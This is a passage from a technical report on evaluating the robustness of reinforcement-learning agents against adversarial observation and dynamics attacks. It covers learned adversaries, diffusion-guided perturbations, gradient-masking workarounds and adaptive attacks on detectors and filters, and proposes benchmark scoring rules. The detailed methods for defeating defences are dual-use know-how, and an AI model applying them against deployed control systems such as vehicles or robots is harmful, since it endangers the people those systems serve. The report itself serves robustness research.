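The value of a victim under attack satisfies the recursion given at the start of the report. Let $W^\nu(s) = -\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)$, so that the adversary $\nu$ wants $W$ to be large. Reversing the sign of the recursion and collecting the terms that depend on the false observation $\hat s$ gives

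$$W^{\nu}(s) = \hat r(s,\nu(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s, \nu(s))\, W^{\nu}(s')$$

$$\hat r(s,\hat s) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)R(s,a,s')$$

Here $\hat p$ is the transition probability of the adversary's environment, as defined for the `AdversaryEnv` wrapper. The equation for $W^\nu$ is the usual one for the value of a policy in an MDP, with the permitted false observations as its actions. The best adversary therefore satisfies

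$$W^{*}(s) = \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \Big[\hat r(s,\hat s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)\,W^{*}(s')\Big]$$

Under mild conditions, an MDP has a policy that is best in every state, so a single adversary can do the most damage possible wherever the episode starts. This adversary needs no memory or randomness.

The equation also shows how Robust Sarsa falls short. Its $Q$ is the value of an action if the victim is not attacked afterwards. Minimising that value is one round of improvement, starting from an adversary that does nothing. Finding the best adversary takes many more rounds, because it must account for its own later attacks.

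The derivation requires the victim to stay fixed. It also requires the victim to base each action only on the current observation, unless the state includes the victim's memory. A defence that changes between episodes violates the first requirement. For example, PROTECTED, from *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), keeps several policies and draws one at random for each episode, with higher probability for those that have earned high returns. An adversary trained against the initial probabilities may later face a quite different victim.

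The weakness can be in the policy itself rather than in a neural network. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* demonstrates this in a small grid world, where an agent with an exactly computed policy has to reach a target worth 1 point while avoiding traps that each subtract 1 point. The adversary can report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. The best adversary sends the agent into a trap repeatedly, so the agent's total reward falls without limit. A policy that remembered past observations almost cancelled this adversary's effect.

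For larger tasks, the adversary is a neural network trained with PPO or another standard algorithm in an environment like `AdversaryEnv`. This attack, often called SA-RL, doesn't need access to the victim's gradients or weights, but it does need a simulator in which the victim can fail many times. On Ant, Robust Sarsa reduced an undefended agent's return from 5,687 to 268, which means the robot almost stopped moving. SA-RL reduced the return to −872 by making the robot walk backwards.

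### PA-AD splits the work between a director and an actor

SA-RL has to learn a perturbation for every feature, which on a game screen of 84 by 84 pixels means over 7,000 numbers per step. The victim's policy may have only a handful of actions, so Sun, Zheng and colleagues' method, PA-AD, searches the space of actions instead. A learned policy called the director chooses what the victim should do, and an optimisation routine called the actor looks for a false observation that would make the victim do it.

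For a victim that always takes its highest-rated action, the director picks a target action $\hat a$. The actor then solves

$$\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \Big[\pi(\hat a \mid \hat s) - \max_{a \ne \hat a} \pi(a \mid \hat s)\Big]$$

If the result is positive, the victim takes the target action. On LunarLander, the director chooses among four engine commands instead of learning eight perturbations. It might learn to choose a side engine just before touchdown, while the actor finds the change in the readings that makes the victim fire it. The director receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed, as in SA-RL.

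When the victim samples its actions from a probability distribution, the director outputs a direction in which to change the probabilities, and the actor changes them as far in that direction as the budget allows. Sun, Zheng and colleagues prove that at least one optimal attack always makes such a maximal change, so there is no need to search smaller ones. When actions are continuous, the director outputs a target action and the actor brings the victim's action as close to it as possible.

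In PA-AD, the best director combined with the actor is provably a strongest possible adversary, provided the actor solves its problem exactly. In practice, the actor takes gradient steps and can fail. PA-AD also needs the victim's weights. If a defence makes the gradients useless, the actor fails even with a perfect director, while SA-RL can still learn.

PA-AD's smaller search space makes a large difference on Atari games. Sun, Zheng and colleagues trained SA-RL and PA-AD for the same number of steps against DQN agents. On Pong, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.0002, SA-RL reduced the return only from 21 to 20, while PA-AD reduced it to −21. MinBest reduced it to −10 and MAD to 15, so MinBest, a simple gradient attack, was much stronger than the more elaborate MAD and SA-RL. Newer attacks are therefore not reliably stronger on a new task.

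### The same defended agents under five attacks

The following returns, each averaged over 50 episodes, come from Sun, Zheng and colleagues' tests on simulated robots. SA-PPO is the penalty method of Zhang and colleagues. ATLA-PPO combines a similar penalty with memory and training against an SA-RL adversary. PA-ATLA-PPO trains against PA-AD instead.

| Task and ε | Agent | No attack | Random | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
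|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,710 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| | ATLA-PPO | 3,291 | 3,165 | 2,814 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| | PA-ATLA-PPO | 3,449 | 3,325 | 3,145 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker, 0.05 | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| | ATLA-PPO | 3,842 | 3,927 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| | PA-ATLA-PPO | 4,178 | 4,129 | 4,024 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
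| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| | ATLA-PPO | 6,157 | 6,164 | 5,790 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| | PA-ATLA-PPO | 6,289 | 6,215 | 5,961 | 5,226 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant, 0.15 | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| | ATLA-PPO | 5,359 | 5,366 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| | PA-ATLA-PPO | 5,469 | 5,496 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

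Before PA-AD, the worst known return of ATLA-PPO on Ant was 3,765, or 70 per cent of its clean return. PA-AD reduced it to 220 without a larger budget. On HalfCheetah, ATLA-PPO's worst-case lead over SA-PPO shrank from 1,778 points to 64. Anyone choosing between the two defences from the older results would have greatly overestimated ATLA-PPO's advantage under attack.

No single attack produces all the lowest returns. PA-ATLA-PPO on Hopper scores 2,521 under PA-AD, the attack it trained against, but only 1,529 under SA-RL. Testing it with PA-AD alone would have overstated its worst known return by almost 1,000 points. On Walker, Robust Sarsa lowers ATLA-PPO's return more than SA-RL does. In theory, the best adversary SA-RL could learn is at least as strong as Robust Sarsa, but a particular training run may not find it.

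Sun, Zheng and colleagues highlight the agents with the highest average across the five attacks. On Walker, SA-PPO has a higher average than ATLA-PPO (3,259 against 3,178) but a lower worst case (1,042 against 1,224). The worst-case gap is small relative to the variation between episodes, so it doesn't establish that ATLA-PPO is better. A more basic problem with the average is that adding another weak attack to the set raises it, even though the agent has not changed.

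### Diffusion-guided attacks leave the norm ball

The attacks described so far keep every feature within ε of its true value. Such an attack can add faint noise to an image of a pedestrian but can't remove the pedestrian. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that several defences look strong only because of this limit. Their attack, SHIFT, aims to produce a realistic image instead of limiting pixel changes.

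SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. The attacker trains this model on ordinary play, to generate the next image from the last four images and actions. Each environment needs its own model, but the same one works against different victims. During an attack, two further adjustments steer the process:

1. Policy guidance changes the emerging image so that the victim's response to it has a lower value in the true state. If $\tilde s$ is the unfinished image and $\sigma_i^2$ the noise variance at step $i$, the adjustment is $-\sigma_i^2 \nabla_{\tilde s} \log Q^{\pi}(s, \pi(\tilde s))$.
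2. Realism guidance uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct normal images. It reconstructs strange images badly, so the attack changes the image to reduce the reconstruction error.

SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each false image from the true history, so the scene stays close to the real one but may lack an object. In a driving example, it removes a pedestrian from a crossing. SHIFT-I generates each image from the false images the victim has already received, which builds up a consistent but imaginary episode. In the same example, it makes the car appear to have already passed the crossing.

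Sun, Liu and colleagues tested five defences. SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN change how the agent trains. DMBP uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the true observation, and DP-DQN combines a diffusion model with a cautious policy. The table gives average returns over ten runs with an attack at every step. Without an attacker, the undefended DQN agent scored 34.1 on Freeway, a road-crossing game, and 40.3 in the AirSim driving simulator.

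| Agent | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | AirSim, SHIFT-O | AirSim, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, undefended | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

On Freeway, DP-DQN still scored 29.0 against both PGD and PA-AD at a budget of 15/255. Rotating the image by one degree, which requires no knowledge of the policy, reduced its score to 27.2. SHIFT-I reduced it to 10.6 and changed the chosen action at 51 per cent of steps. This supports the argument that resistance to small pixel changes is weak evidence of resistance to changes in what the image shows. However, SHIFT was tested on only five defences, which is not enough to support the claim that it breaks all known defences. SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN, for example,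 kept more than half of the undefended agent's clean score on Freeway against SHIFT.

Sun, Liu and colleagues also ran both versions at 25 per cent of steps, choosing the steps where the victim's best and worst actions differ most in value. At the other steps, SHIFT-O sends the true image, and in the shooting game Doom this weaker version reduced the undefended agent's return only from 75.4 to 55.0. SHIFT-I keeps sending generated images and switches off only the policy guidance, so even at "25 per cent" the victim receives false observations throughout. On Freeway, SHIFT-I at 25 per cent did more damage to DP-DQN than the full version did (a return of 7.4 against 10.6).

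SHIFT has no perturbation budget ε, so its results can't be plotted on a curve of return against budget. They belong in a separate table, with measures of how realistic its images are and how close they are to the true ones. A benchmark should also include a policy that ignores its observations, because when SHIFT-I replaces the whole episode with an imaginary one, the observations may contain no information about the true images that any defence could use.

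### Queries, training steps and tuning

A limit on perturbations doesn't limit how much computation an attack uses. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) found that papers on classifiers often compared attacks with unequal numbers of queries, which favours the attack that makes more. Counting iterations doesn't solve this, since one iteration may involve several passes through the model, and restarts multiply the number of passes.

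AttackBench counts every forward pass (computing an output) and backward pass (computing a gradient) that an attack runs through the model. When an attack reaches the limit on passes, AttackBench stops it and keeps the best perturbed image it found. Many attacks return their last attempt instead, even if an earlier one was better. A comparison of 102 implementations of 20 attacks uncovered five programming errors, and different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results.

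To score an attack, AttackBench measures the area $A$ under the curve of the model's accuracy against ε. A smaller area means a stronger attack. It also builds a reference by taking, for each image, the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found. If the reference has area $A^\star$ and brings the accuracy down to zero at $\varepsilon_0$, and the model's clean accuracy is $\rho$, the attack's score is

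$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^\star}$$

Suppose $\rho = 0.9$, $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$, $A = 0.045$ and $A^\star = 0.03$. The score is (0.09 − 0.045)/(0.09 − 0.03) = 0.75, so the attack achieves three quarters of what the combined attacks show to be possible. *AttackBenchLib* (Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues) provides the procedure as a Python library. The library requires labelled inputs scaled from 0 to 1 and does not handle episodes or returns, so for agents it can check only the code that attacks a single decision.

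The query counter also works for agents, but the reference should be the attack that gives the agent the lowest average return over many episodes. Picking the most damaging attack for each episode after seeing the results would count low returns caused by chance as damage done by the attack.

Testing agents also requires a second budget, for training the attacker. PGD with 50 steps and 5 restarts takes 250 forward and 250 backward passes per observation, or 25 million passes in total for 50 episodes of 1,000 steps. Once trained, a learned adversary needs only one pass through its own network per step, but training it can take a lot of computation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* tries 100 to 200 adversaries per victim, with different learning rates and other PPO settings, and reports the most damaging one. If 150 adversaries each trained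 for 2 million steps, testing one defence at one ε would take 300 million training steps.

Much of this effort goes into tuning, which has to be repeated for every defence. Settings that work against an undefended agent may fail against a smoother policy, and reusing them would make the defence look stronger than it is. Sun, Zheng and colleagues report that PA-AD is less sensitive to its settings than SA-RL, which makes it useful when resources are limited. Every defence should get the same number of tuning trials. Doubling that number for one or two defences is a good test of whether it was large enough. If their returns under attack fall sharply, the published figures would mostly reflect when tuning stopped rather than how robust the defences are.

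Selecting the worst of many adversaries also biases the result. Suppose that 150 equally strong adversaries each play 50 episodes and that returns have a standard deviation of 1,000. The standard error of each average is about 141, and the lowest of the 150 averages will typically be about 370 points below the true value by chance alone. The evaluator should select the adversary on one set of episodes and report its result on another.

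### WMAttack's automatic search

*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu et al., 2026) automates the choice of attack configuration for agents that learn a model of their surroundings, such as DreamerV3. A configuration specifies the type of attack, ε, the number of steps and restarts, and how to divide the effort among the agent's decisions. For a new task, WMAttack starts with configurations that worked on tasks where the agent's internal states behaved similarly. A language model then proposes changes based on the results. WMAttack uses short trials to find promising configurations and longer trials to confirm them.

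The score that guides the search is

$$U = D + 0.25F - 0.15\log(1+T) - 0.05V, \qquad D = \frac{J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{attacked}}}{|J_{\text{clean}}| + 1}$$

$J$ is the average return, $F$ the share of actions that the attack changes, $T$ the running time and $V$ a measure of how much the attacked returns vary. On 26 Atari games, WMAttack achieved an average loss $D$ of 1.034, against 0.446 for random search and 0.497 for a search guided by a language model that did not use the earlier tasks. On 20 control tasks, WMAttack achieved 0.682, against 0.352 for random search and 0.319 for the search guided by a language model. WMAttack had the same number of trials but took longer, at 106 minutes on Atari against 73 for random search, and 120 minutes on the control tasks against 59.

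The Atari average includes a loss of 7.146 from one game, PrivateEye. Without it, WMAttack averages 0.79 and the other two searches 0.41 and 0.42, so WMAttack's advantage remains but is smaller. In Freeway, every attack scored exactly 0, although the selected attack changed 52 per cent of actions. A victim that scores nothing even without an attacker would produce this result, and such a victim can't be used to test attacks.

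Two features of WMAttack need to change before it can rank defences. It searches over ε along with the attack's other settings, so each victim may be tested at a different perturbation budget. The stated range is 2 to 20 brightness levels out of 255, yet the best configurations for six Atari games use 22 or 26. A benchmark should run a separate search at each fixed ε. The score also penalises slow attacks, so the search can select a weaker attack because it is faster. On Hero, it selected an attack with a loss of 0.643 over a slower one with a loss of 0.772. An evaluator should set a time limit in advance, then choose the attack that gives the lowest return within it.

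### Finding the worst physics

When the threat is altered dynamics, the attacker searches over physical parameters such as mass and friction. A grid like the one in RRLS soon becomes too large to evaluate as parameters are added, because ten values for each of six parameters make a million combinations. Its points can also be far apart. Ten equally spaced friction values from 0.1 to 4.0 go from 0.1 straight to 0.53, so they miss even HalfCheetah's normal value of 0.4.

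The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) spends its trials where the victim does badly:

1. It draws a small group of parameter combinations from a normal distribution and runs the finished policy on each.
2. It ranks them by return and moves the centre of the distribution towards those with the lowest returns.
3. It stretches the distribution along directions that have lowered the return, narrows it along the others, adjusts its overall width and draws a new group.

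CMA-ES needs no gradients from the simulator. A common default is to test 7 combinations per round for three parameters and 9 for six, so 100 rounds require 700 or 900 evaluations. The number of evaluations grows far more slowly than in a grid search, but CMA-ES is not guaranteed to find the worst point. It may settle in one bad region, such as low friction with a heavy torso, and miss a worse one elsewhere. Noisy returns can also make it rank combinations incorrectly.

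A grid covers the whole range evenly, so it gives a useful average as well as a minimum. CMA-ES concentrates on bad regions, so the average over the points it visits isn't useful. For up to three parameters, a coarse grid followed by CMA-ES from its worst few points combines the advantages of both. With more parameters, several CMA-ES runs from random starting points are more practical. Every defence should get the same number of evaluations, and its final worst case should be measured on fresh episodes. Both searches assume that the physics stays constant during an episode. If it can change at every step, the attacker again has an MDP to solve and needs a learned adversary.

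### A minimum attack set and the rule for scoring it

The following set is a reasonable minimum for an observation benchmark in which the attacker knows the policy:

| Attack | Short lists of numbers, such as LunarLander | Images | What to fix for every defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Yes | Yes | Distribution and seeds |
| PGD against the preferred action, and towards the worst one where action values exist | Yes | Yes | Steps and restarts |
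| MAD from random starting points | Yes | Yes | Steps and restarts |
| Robust Sarsa | For continuous actions | For continuous actions | Number of value functions |
| SA-RL | Yes | Only with a large training budget | Training steps and number of adversaries |
| PA-AD | Yes | Yes | Training steps, number of directors and steps of the actor |
| SHIFT | No | In a separate table | Training data, frequency and history used |

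The score of a defence at a given ε is its lowest average return under any attack in the set. A perturbation that is allowed at ε = 0.05 is also allowed at ε = 0.1, so results from smaller budgets count as well. If $\bar J_k(\varepsilon')$ is the average return under attack $k$ at budget $\varepsilon'$, the score is

$$\hat J(\varepsilon) = \min_{k,\;\varepsilon' \le \varepsilon} \bar J_k(\varepsilon')$$

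The clean return counts as the result at $\varepsilon' = 0$, because an attacker can choose to do nothing. SA-PPO on Ant therefore gets no credit for scoring 694 points more with random noise than without it. The formula also prevents a failed training run at a large ε from making the defence look more robust at that ε than at a smaller ε. Under this rule, PA-ATLA-PPO has the highest score on all four robot tasks in the earlier table.

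Liu and colleagues object to judging agents by the worst case alone, because real attackers may have to get past protected sensors and may lack the computing power to learn a strong attack. They add that an agent prepared for the worst can perform poorly when attacks are weak or absent. This is a good reason to publish the return under every attack beside the score. A user who expects only sensor noise can then look up the return for that case, but an average over all the attacks would describe an attacker who picks a method at random.

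## Attacking the defence together with the policy

An oblivious attack computes its perturbation for a system that the benchmark doesn't run. Write $\pi$ for the policy and $g$ for the filter, detector or denoiser in front of it. The defended agent acts on $g(\hat o)$, where $\hat o$ is the false observation. The two kinds of attack solve different problems:

$$\text{oblivious: } \max_{\hat o \in B(o)} L(\pi, \hat o) \qquad\qquad \text{adaptive: } \max_{\hat o \in B(o)} L(\pi, g(\hat o))$$

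An oblivious test therefore shows whether perturbations made for the undefended policy still work after $g$ has changed them. An informed attacker would make perturbations for the defended agent, and the test provides little evidence about those.

Suppose a detector on the lander rejects any tilt reading that differs from the previous one by more than 0.04 radians. An oblivious attack that starts at its full strength of 0.05 triggers the detector immediately. If the craft is flying steadily, an attacker who knows the rule can add 0.01 per step and reach 0.05 after five steps without triggering it. Oblivious tests also favour a denoiser trained on perturbations computed against the bare policy, because the test perturbations resemble its training examples.

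*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defence later changes, even in response to the attack, evaluating it requires a new adaptive attack.

### A moving average against an attacker who knows it

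If an attacker adds $\delta_t$ at step $t$, the three-step moving average in Mohan and colleagues' library gives the policy

$$\bar o_t = \frac{o_t + o_{t-1} + o_{t-2}}{3} + \frac{\delta_t + \delta_{t-1} + \delta_{t-2}}{3}$$

The second term is what remains of the attack. It can never exceed ε, but its typical size depends on how the perturbations vary over time. If the perturbation of one feature has mean zero and standard deviation σ, with correlations $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ between values one and two steps apart, the variance after filtering is

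$$\sigma^2 \cdot \frac{3 + 4\rho_1 + 2\rho_2}{9}$$

For independent perturbations both correlations are 0, so the variance falls to a third and the standard deviation to 58 per cent of its original value. A perturbation that alternates between +ε and −ε has $\rho_1 = -1$ and $\rho_2 = 1$, and the filter reduces its amplitude to ε/3. For a constant perturbation both correlations are 1, so the filter removes nothing.

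The filter therefore does not reduce the error when an attacker reports the lander's tilt as 0.05 radians too high throughout the episode. The lander may even do worse with the filter than without it, because its readings are then delayed as well as wrong. A median over five readings has the same weakness, since adding 0.05 to all five also adds 0.05 to their median.

The filter does limit how quickly the error can change. If the attacker switches from +ε to −ε, the filtered error is ε/3 at the first step, −ε/3 at the second and −ε at the third. This weakens attacks that rely on sudden reversals, perhaps to make the lander rock from side to side.

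Computing gradients through the filter is not enough to find the persistent attack. The derivative of $\bar o_t$ with respect to the current observation is 1/3, and FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so this factor has no effect. The attack evaluates the gradient at the averaged observation, but it still chooses each perturbation for its immediate effect, even though that perturbation stays in the filter for two more steps. A better attack chooses one δ to hold for $m$ steps:

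$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{j=0}^{m-1} L\big(\pi, \bar o_{t+j}(\delta)\big)$$

This requires a forecast of the next few observations, though when $m$ is small the current observation may be a good enough forecast. A learned adversary that observes the filter's memory can find the same strategy by trial and error.

Even an oblivious attack may be persistent by accident, because consecutive states are similar and the gradient often keeps its sign for many steps. The filter's score under such an attack then depends largely on how often that policy's gradient changes sign. Mohan and colleagues found that smoothing performed consistently well, but only against oblivious attacks.

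### Three ways a defence can hide its gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the weakness. Athalye and colleagues looked for it in nine defences for image classifiers, from papers accepted at one machine learning conference in 2018. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of masking that follows from the defence's design. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the threat model each paper had set.

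| Form | Cause | Remedy | Example for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | An operation with no useful derivative, or numerical errors | Use a smooth approximation when computing the gradient | Rounding; a detector that switches between two outputs |
| Stochastic gradients | Randomness in the defence, so that one gradient is a poor estimate | Average the gradient over many random draws | Gaussian noise added to observations |
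| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A long chain of computations, such as an optimisation loop | Search over other variables that avoid the loop, or approximate it | A denoiser that refines its output in many steps |

If the defence is smooth, differentiating through the defence and the policy together is often enough. It isn't enough if the defence rounds readings, because the gradient is then zero almost everywhere, even where an attacker can change the policy's input. For example, Mohan and colleagues' feature-squeezing filter rounds each reading to 4 bits, or 16 levels, which are 0.133 apart if readings run from −1 to 1. With ε = 0.05 and evenly spread readings, the attacker can push three quarters of them across a rounding boundary. The policy's input then jumps by 0.133, more than two and a half times ε.

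Athalye and colleagues' remedy for such cases is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real filter when it computes the output, but uses a smooth substitute when it computes the gradient. Filters usually return something close to their input, so the simplest substitute is a function that returns its input unchanged:

$$\nabla_{o}\, L(\pi, g(o))\Big|_{o=\hat o} \;\approx\; \nabla_{o}\, L(\pi, o)\Big|_{o = g(\hat o)}$$

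The attack rounds the observation, computes the policy's gradient at the rounded value and applies it to the unrounded one. This takes more iterations than an exact gradient would. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute on the forward pass as well as the backward pass was much less effective, and against one defence it didn't work at all.

For a random defence, expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over $k$ draws $z_i$ of the defence's randomness:

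$$\nabla_{\hat o}\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[L(\pi, g(\hat o, z))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_{\hat o}\, L(\pi, g(\hat o, z_i))$$

One defence randomly switches off parts of the network. An attack used ten random draws to get useful gradients and reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Athalye and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence draws its random values but can't predict them. An evaluator can accidentally make these values predictable. In Mohan and colleagues' library, the attack and the defence receive the same random seed. If the noise filter draws its noise from that seed, an attack could reproduce the noise exactly, so the attack and the defence need separate seeds.

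The third remedy is to change the variable that the attacker searches over. If $g$ runs an optimisation loop that turns its input into a typical-looking image, the attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs $g$ leaves unchanged ($g(h(z)) = h(z)$). The attacker can then search over $z$ and skip the loop.

Several of the broken defences resemble those used for agents. BPDA reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, a denoiser, from a claimed 46 per cent under attack to 9 per cent. Accuracy with a set of image transformations that included JPEG compression fell from more than 60 per cent to zero. Against Defense-GAN, another denoiser, the attack succeeded on only 45 per cent of images. Adversarial training with PGD didn't mask its gradients and kept 47 per cent accuracy. These figures show how much a result can depend on whether the attack accounts for the filter, though they don't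 predict what will happen to an agent's return.

Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 iterations per image and consider it meaningless to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand. For an agent, 1,000 iterations with 25 random draws at each of 1,000 steps would take 25 million gradients per episode. It takes less computation to record a few hundred decisions, increase the number of iterations on those until the loss stops rising, and use that number in the full test.

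### A detector and a denoiser under adaptive attack

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) tests a defence with two recurrent networks, a detector and a denoiser. The detector learns to reconstruct normal sequences of observations and raises an alarm if any number in its reconstruction differs from the input by more than a threshold. The denoiser then estimates the true observation and passes this estimate to the policy. If there is no alarm, the policy receives the observation unchanged.

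Xiong and colleagues recorded at least 10,000 episodes for each robot without an attacker, then computed perturbations for those recordings to train the denoiser. The robot never has to act under attack to collect this training data, which could matter for a real machine that breaks when it falls. The policy's weights also stay unchanged. Without an attack, the defended agents kept between 91 and 100 per cent of the original return.

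The test used four attacks on five simulated robots, each with a TD3 and a PPO policy. Three of the attacks are familiar. The "opposite" attack is a form of MAD, the Q-function attack minimises an estimated action value, as Robust Sarsa does, and the optimal attack is a learned adversary. The fourth, the enchanting attack, uses a planner to choose a harmful action and then looks for a perturbation that makes the policy take it. The defence helped a great deal against oblivious versions of these attacks. On Ant with PPO, for example, it raised the return under the opposite attack from −351 to 5,404.

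Xiong and colleagues then gave the attacker access to both networks. Each table cell shows the defended agent's return under the oblivious attack, followed by the change when the attack became adaptive.

| Agent | No attack | Opposite | Q-function | Optimal | Enchanting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,506 | 2,219 (+63%) | 3,328 (+6%) | 2,814 (+17%) | 3,287 (+4%) |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,201 | 2,615 (−16%) | 3,569 (−18%) | 3,068 (−12%) | 2,751 (−11%) |
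| Walker2d, TD3 | 4,712 | 4,005 (+19%) | 4,329 (+10%) | 4,772 (0%) | 4,538 (+5%) |
| Walker2d, PPO | 3,980 | 1,785 (+12%) | 4,737 (−18%) | 1,393 (−16%) | 1,741 (+17%) |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 8,935 | 8,946 (−14%) | 8,471 (+6%) | 8,174 (+8%) | 8,838 (+3%) |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 7,634 | 6,115 (−23%) | 4,218 (+10%) | 3,765 (+17%) | 4,477 (+20%) |
| Ant, TD3 | 5,804 | 3,516 (−28%) | 2,137 (−17%) | 2,809 (−14%) | 4,729 (−18%) |
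| Ant, PPO | 5,538 | 5,404 (−24%) | 1,042 (+40%) | 4,574 (+11%) | 5,497 (−22%) |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 5,438 | 4,849 (+9%) | 4,042 (+28%) | 5,130 (−3%) | 5,125 (−6%) |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,429 | 3,161 (+28%) | 3,508 (+23%) | 3,630 (+1%) | 1,695 (+6%) |

The return rose in 23 of the 40 cases, and the largest fall, on Ant with TD3, was a seemingly mild 28 per cent. An attacker who knows the defence can always send the oblivious perturbation, so a well-optimised adaptive attack should never do less damage, apart from random variation. On Hopper with TD3, the return rose 63 per cent to about 3,617, which is higher than the same agent's return without any attack, so that adaptive attack evidently failed.

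Xiong and colleagues attribute the increases to the randomness of the two networks and to the difficulty of fooling the detector and the policy at once. The standard way to handle the randomness is to average over it, but their description of the attack doesn't include this step. The difficulty of fooling both may come from how they set up the attack. It tries to avoid an alarm, but it optimises the perturbation for the policy with the denoiser, which is used only when the detector raises an alarm. If the attack avoids the alarm, the perturbation was optimised for the wrong function.

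The formulas in the paper's appendix also conflict with the main text. According to the text, the attacker should reduce the detector's reconstruction error to stay below the threshold. The appendix instead maximises the distance between the detector's reconstruction and the true observation. The detector's input is the false observation, which is within ε of the true one, so pushing the reconstruction far from the true observation also pushes it away from the input and triggers the alarm. If the code followed these formulas, the attack made itself easier to detect.

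A stronger test would try the two routes separately. With $C$ as the detector's threshold and det and den as the two networks, the attacker can stay hidden and attack the bare policy,

$$\min_{\hat o \in B(o)} Q\big(o, \pi(\hat o)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\mathrm{det}(\hat o) - \hat o\|_\infty \le C$$

or trigger the alarm on purpose and attack the policy through the denoiser,

$$\min_{\hat o \in B(o)} Q\big(o, \pi(\mathrm{den}(\hat o))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\mathrm{det}(\hat o) - \hat o\|_\infty > C$$

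At each step, the attacker would use whichever gives the lower value. Xiong and colleagues' attacks also skipped steps where the agent's estimated value was high, to use few perturbations. Attacking every step might therefore do more damage.

The defence did even worse than the 28 per cent figure on Ant with PPO, where the oblivious Q-function attack left a return of 1,042, or 19 per cent of the return without an attack. The adaptive version was weaker, so a summary based only on the adaptive attacks would miss this failure. The attack set should therefore include both oblivious and adaptive attacks.

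The same study compares its detector and denoiser with ATLA, the training-time defence that uses a learned adversary. The detector and denoiser had the higher worst-case return in five of ten comparisons, but the comparison favours them because they faced only oblivious attacks. ATLA has no separate component for an attacker to overlook, so every attack on it targets the whole defended agent. Any ranking that mixes filters and retrained policies has the same bias unless the attacks on the filters are adaptive.

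### Timing and image filters in ARB4WM

ARB4WM, published four years later, includes adaptive attacks in its standard procedure. Zhang, Tan and colleagues trained four agents of the Dreamer family (Dreamer, R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro) with the same training budget and model size. The agents differ mainly in how they learn to compress camera images. The 20 tasks are split evenly between robot manipulation and control tasks such as walking or balancing a pole. The evaluation uses single-step and ten-step attacks, and each result is an average over 20 runs.

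The main score is the area under the curve of return against ε, rescaled so that an agent with a perfect return at every ε scores 1. On the control tasks, R2-Dreamer scored 0.82 under random noise and between 0.35 and 0.42 under the five attacks. On the manipulation tasks, it scored 0.87 under noise and between 0.47 and 0.65 under attack. It had the highest average of the four agents on both sets of tasks.

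Zhang, Tan and colleagues studied timing by attacking only some of the frames in four of the control tasks. The attack columns below are averages over the five attacks and exclude the random noise.

| Frames attacked | R2-Dreamer, noise | R2-Dreamer, attacks | Dreamer-InfoNCE, noise | Dreamer-InfoNCE, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| First half of the episode | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
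| Second half of the episode | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Every 2nd | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Every 4th | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Every 6th | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

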